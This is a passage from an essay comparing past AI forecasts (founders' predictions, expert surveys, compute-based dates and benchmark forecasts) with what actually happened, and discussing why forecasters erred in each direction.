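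Many people at the laboratories expect that interval to be much shorter, because they think machines that can do AI research will soon design better machines, which will quickly learn the remaining jobs. Other researchers have long doubted this. In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents considered the argument for an intelligence explosion more likely right than wrong, 21% put it at about even, and 50% thought it was probably wrong. The typical respondent gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, but an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Researchers may have changed their minds in the ten years since, but the disagreement is factual and would remain if everybody used the same definition.

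Portfolio notes that the median expert on the panel expects far less progress in the near future than the heads of the leading laboratories do. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the panel's median expert has been substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks in short-term questions.

Staff at AI laboratories know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, which helps them predict the next year or two. This knowledge is less help in predicting how long AI will take to go from programming well to running a school well. Their employers also raise money on the promise of AGI, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work there, just as they were more likely to attend an AGI conference in 2009.

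## Earlier forecasts compared with what happened

The dates that AI's founders forecast passed long ago, and many newer forecasts about particular tasks and test scores can now be checked too. The founders expected far too much progress, while recent forecasters have more often expected too little, at least on tests. It is too early to check the dates around 2042 to 2050 that recent surveys produced.

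### What the founders wrote

Several of the best-known early predictions, as Muehlhauser found, look different in the original from the versions people usually quote.

| Forecast | Date implied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Wrong by 30 years |
| Simon, 1957: machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" | None | Untestable |
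| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1959: a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Wrong on any reading close to human ability |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1970: a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us "within our lifetime" | 2016, when he died | Too hedged to be wrong |
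| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the 1990s | Wrong |
| *Life*, 1970, quoting Minsky: average human intelligence in "three to eight years" | 1973–1978 | Minsky denied saying it |
| McCarthy, 1972: perhaps five years, perhaps 500 | 1977–2472 | Still open |

In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be capable of doing every job by 1980. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose a machine keeps accounts ten times as fast as a person and washes dishes twice as fast. If machines are scarce, their owner should use them for the accounts and hire people for the dishes. Simon's two expectations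 were therefore consistent, but he was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, gave error margins. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. This assumed that someone would build the machine within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 16 years, and in 1970 he thought the machine that would cause it was 24 years away. His margins were too narrow. His 1965 forecast that such a machine was "more probable than not" before 2000 also failed, but one failure can't refute a forecast of slightly better than even odds.

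The *Life* quotation is the least reliable. The article's author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the Stanford Research Institute, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation attributed to him "made up". But he was not a cautious forecaster, since his 1967 prediction is in his own book. He later said he had shared McCarthy's uncertainty in 1970, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

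### The cautious and the critical

The earliest version of McCarthy's "five to 500 years" that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, but McCarthy had used the same range in a letter to Donald Michie in April 1972. He wrote that fundamental discoveries had yet to be made, that they might need a Newton or an Einstein, and that the wait might be 500 years or only five. Michie was organising a conference on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, establishes from the archives that McCarthy told Michie the conference might waste everyone's time, but attended it.

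McCarthy had a good reason to give a range, since nobody can schedule a discovery. But the forecast was not very informative, because someone who expected AI in 1980 and someone who expected it in 2450 could both have agreed with it. McCarthy had probably been more hopeful when he was younger. Hans Moravec, who worked in his laboratory, wrote that McCarthy founded it in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

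Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped propose the Dartmouth meeting, made more accurate predictions without giving a date. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job. Two years later he wrote that research on artificial nerve networks was important but unlikely to produce spectacular results within a decade or two. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. All of this held up well. But most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one.

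The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial early critique, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", as a report for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He described a pattern in which programs quickly solved simple problems and then stalled on harder ones. He attributed this to abilities that people use and the programs lacked. For example, a good chess player notices a promising part of the board before counting out any moves, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence from its context without listing its possible meanings. Programs of the time could replace such abilities only by checking more alternatives, which soon became too numerous to manage.

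Historians of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Some describe him as a badly informed outsider whom researchers rightly ignored. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. James Lighthill's 1973 report made a similar complaint about the number of alternatives programs had to search. Dreyfus carelessly wrote that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules, since neural networks run on digital computers too. He also overestimated how much chess required the human ability he described. He gave no date for human-level AI, and even if he was right about the methods of the 1960s, he made no forecast about those of the 2020s.

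### Is AI always twenty years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to Turing. Only 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. This is the main evidence for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Sotala found little support for another popular idea, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. He checked 37 predictions against the predictors' life expectancies, and only six fell within five years of the expected death.

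To get single dates, the researchers took the midpoint when someone gave a range, so McCarthy's "five to 500 years" would become about 250. They counted a poll as one prediction, its median, which hid any minority who expected a very long wait. Early sceptics often claimed that machines would never think, which cannot be recorded as a date. Partly for that reason, the database contains no prediction from before the 1990s with a wait of more than 50 years.

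Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, needs caution. AI Impacts later published a page called "Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012", and Muehlhauser removed a phrase about experts and novices from *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) when he revised it in July 2016.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the predictions in a cleaned-up version of the collection, which held 65 individual forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in AI risk, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together they account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (His page gives 29 for everyone else, which would make 75 in all, so it is probably a slip for 19.)

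People who read and argue with each other tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With 18 futurists and a correlation of 0.5, that is 18/9.5, or about two people. The collectors were also working for MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of those futurists, and they naturally found the forecasts that circulated nearby. For the years from 1971 to 1992 they found three. The concentration on 15 to 25 years may therefore describe a few social circles rather than AI researchers in general.

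Muehlhauser thinks a weaker version of the joke could still be true. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may choose an estimate between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter one seems rash and a longer one seems overconfident. In the chart he examined in 2015, the median date had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

### Dates based on computing power

Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reached their dates partly by asking when computers would match the brain's processing power. If the brain performs *B* operations a second, $1,000 now buys *C*, and the amount it buys doubles every *d* years, a $1,000 computer will match the brain in

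*t* = *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*) years

In the late 1990s, Moravec estimated *B* from the retina. He reckoned that a computer needed about 10⁹ instructions a second to detect edges and movement as the retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put *B* at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A good desktop computer in 1998 managed about 10⁹, so speed had to increase 100,000 times, or double 16.6 times. At 18 months per doubling, that would take 25 years, until about 2023.

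In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. With this figure, the same computer and the same 18-month doubling time, the formula gives 2034. Kurzweil expected computing to improve faster than that and forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by about 2020, with software catching up by 2029.

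A gaming graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2025 could do around 5 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. This is half of Moravec's figure, so the hardware arrived close to the date his 1998 estimates imply, and earlier than the 2029 to 2039 he gave when he revisited the question in 2009. The card was still 400 times too slow by Kurzweil's figure.

Muehlhauser noted in 2015 that, by one method associated with Moravec, people could already rent the computing power of a brain for about $3 an hour, yet nobody had a machine with human abilities. Most of the AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the main obstacle. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, he wrote, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could live outdoors and find its own energy. Estimates of the human brain's computing power also differ by many orders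 of magnitude, and with an 18-month doubling time each factor of ten moves the forecast date by five years. But forecasters who reasoned from hardware were right that cheap computation would matter a great deal, as AlexNet and the scaling laws later showed.

Legg read Kurzweil around 2000 and settled on an even chance of human-level AI by about 2028, so he won't necessarily be wrong if that year passes without it. He gave the same date to Kruel in 2011 and was still giving it in 2023. Neither his date nor Kurzweil's 2029 has arrived. Both seemed extreme in the 2000s and seem much less so now that AI Impacts reports 2042 for a harder milestone. However, Muehlhauser suspects that Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known calculations had influenced what experts said in surveys, which would make the surveys weaker support for the two dates. Kurzweil's record on other subjects is poor. When volunteers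 checked more than 100 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2019, they judged over half to be plainly false.

### Particular tasks

The 2016 AI Impacts survey also asked when machines would be able to do a list of particular tasks. These are the median dates for an even chance on five of them:

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | People were still winning in 2019 |
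| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025, when the best human score was 90 |

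The forecasts were about 25 years too late for the Putnam and three years too late for essays, about right for poker, and too early for Angry Birds and laundry. The essay forecast didn't improve much as the date approached. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), respondents in mid-2022 still expected AI to need years to write the essays or to answer easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later and could write the essays, but its first version invented facts too often to show that it could answer the questions better than an expert.

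### Test scores

The MATH benchmark is a collection of competition problems for school students. In 2021 the best program solved about 7% of them. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict future scores, and was surprised when they forecast 52% by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% in 2022.

| Made | Forecasters and question | Median forecast | Outcome |
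|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters: MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| 2021 | The same: MMLU, a set of exam questions, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | July 2025 |
| 2022 | AI experts: the same | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI enthusiasts: Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
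| Around the start of 2025 | The same: SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 88% | 81% |
| Around the start of 2025 | The same: FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 41% |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

The 2021 forecasters' one-year prediction for MATH was 37 points too low. They gave a result that high almost no chance, although the website they used limited how wide a range they could enter. A wider range would have made them less overconfident without changing their central guess. A reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the results, pointed out that scores on an earlier language test rose from 7% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The forecasters could have used such cases as a guide, though the reader admitted to thinking of this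 afterwards. The errors were smaller on the other two tests in the set, both in computer vision.

The online forecasting site Metaculus seems to have done much better, but its final forecast doesn't show what its users believed in 2021. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked them to predict the top score by 2025. Their final forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so users could revise their answers as new scores came in.

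The largest set of scored forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three language benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

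The superforecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend.

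Extending past trends doesn't always predict AI progress accurately either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability, and its trend line would have underestimated progress over the latest year. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Extending that trend would have badly underestimated OpenAI's o3, which scored over 75% in December 2024.

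The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has made the same kind of error. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. Soon afterwards GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader replied that the section had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the large difference in percentages reflected only two more problems.

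In spring 2026 a panel of experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A January forecast from Planned Obsolescence for similar tasks at 50% reliability already looked too low by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

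The panel's median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the panel will have underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics too.

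### Forecasts that were too fast

*2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that missed. One AI enthusiast gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025, but none did. Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter in 2025 than any single person, which the review marks as mostly false.

Companies made many such forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but in only a few American cities. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, but closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Musk said in 2019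 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of diagnostic radiology training posts. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only about reading scans. Programs had become very good at finding particular problems on particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. The number of scans to read had also grown.

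### How much the recent errors prove

Hinton's mistake shows why a forecast about a test may not carry over to the job. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which AI surpassed human experts in 2025. Its tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that METR's measure mostly covers software. Companies work hard to raise their scores on popular tests, so those scores can improve faster than general usefulness.

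The scores are imperfect records too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audits the data behind such forecasts and finds that tests changed between versions, testers changed their methods, and many results came from a few sources. Other forecasts are hard to judge right or wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided in the summer that the prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

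The 421 people in Epoch AI's study were unusually optimistic, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They predicted several test results well but underestimated revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. If easy tests were the whole explanation, forecasters should have been too optimistic about practical results like this one. However, revenue doesn't measure how much of anyone's job the systems can do.

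Reporting is also selective, because experts being surprised by AI makes a better story than experts being about right. Complete lists of forecasts protect against this. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades all its own predictions for the year ahead. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 2016 task list includes some forecasts that were too early and some that were too late.

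The organisers of the 2022 tournament chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so selective reporting can't explain its results. All four AI outcomes were better than forecasters expected, but they depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Epoch AI's enthusiasts predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, partly because some of them answered late. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before then.

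Forecasters have most underestimated the speed of AI progress on work that a computer can do alone and that someone can check quickly, such as mathematics and programming. They overestimated it for laundry, cars, carbon capture and hospitals, where progress also depends on equipment, regulators and other people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes both kinds of work, so a researcher who was too cautious about olympiad problems may still be too optimistic about when machines will be able to do everything.

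We also can't identify the best long-range forecasters from their recent results. In the tournament, there was almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about long-term risks. In Epoch AI's study, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 test scores about as well as people who expected it later.
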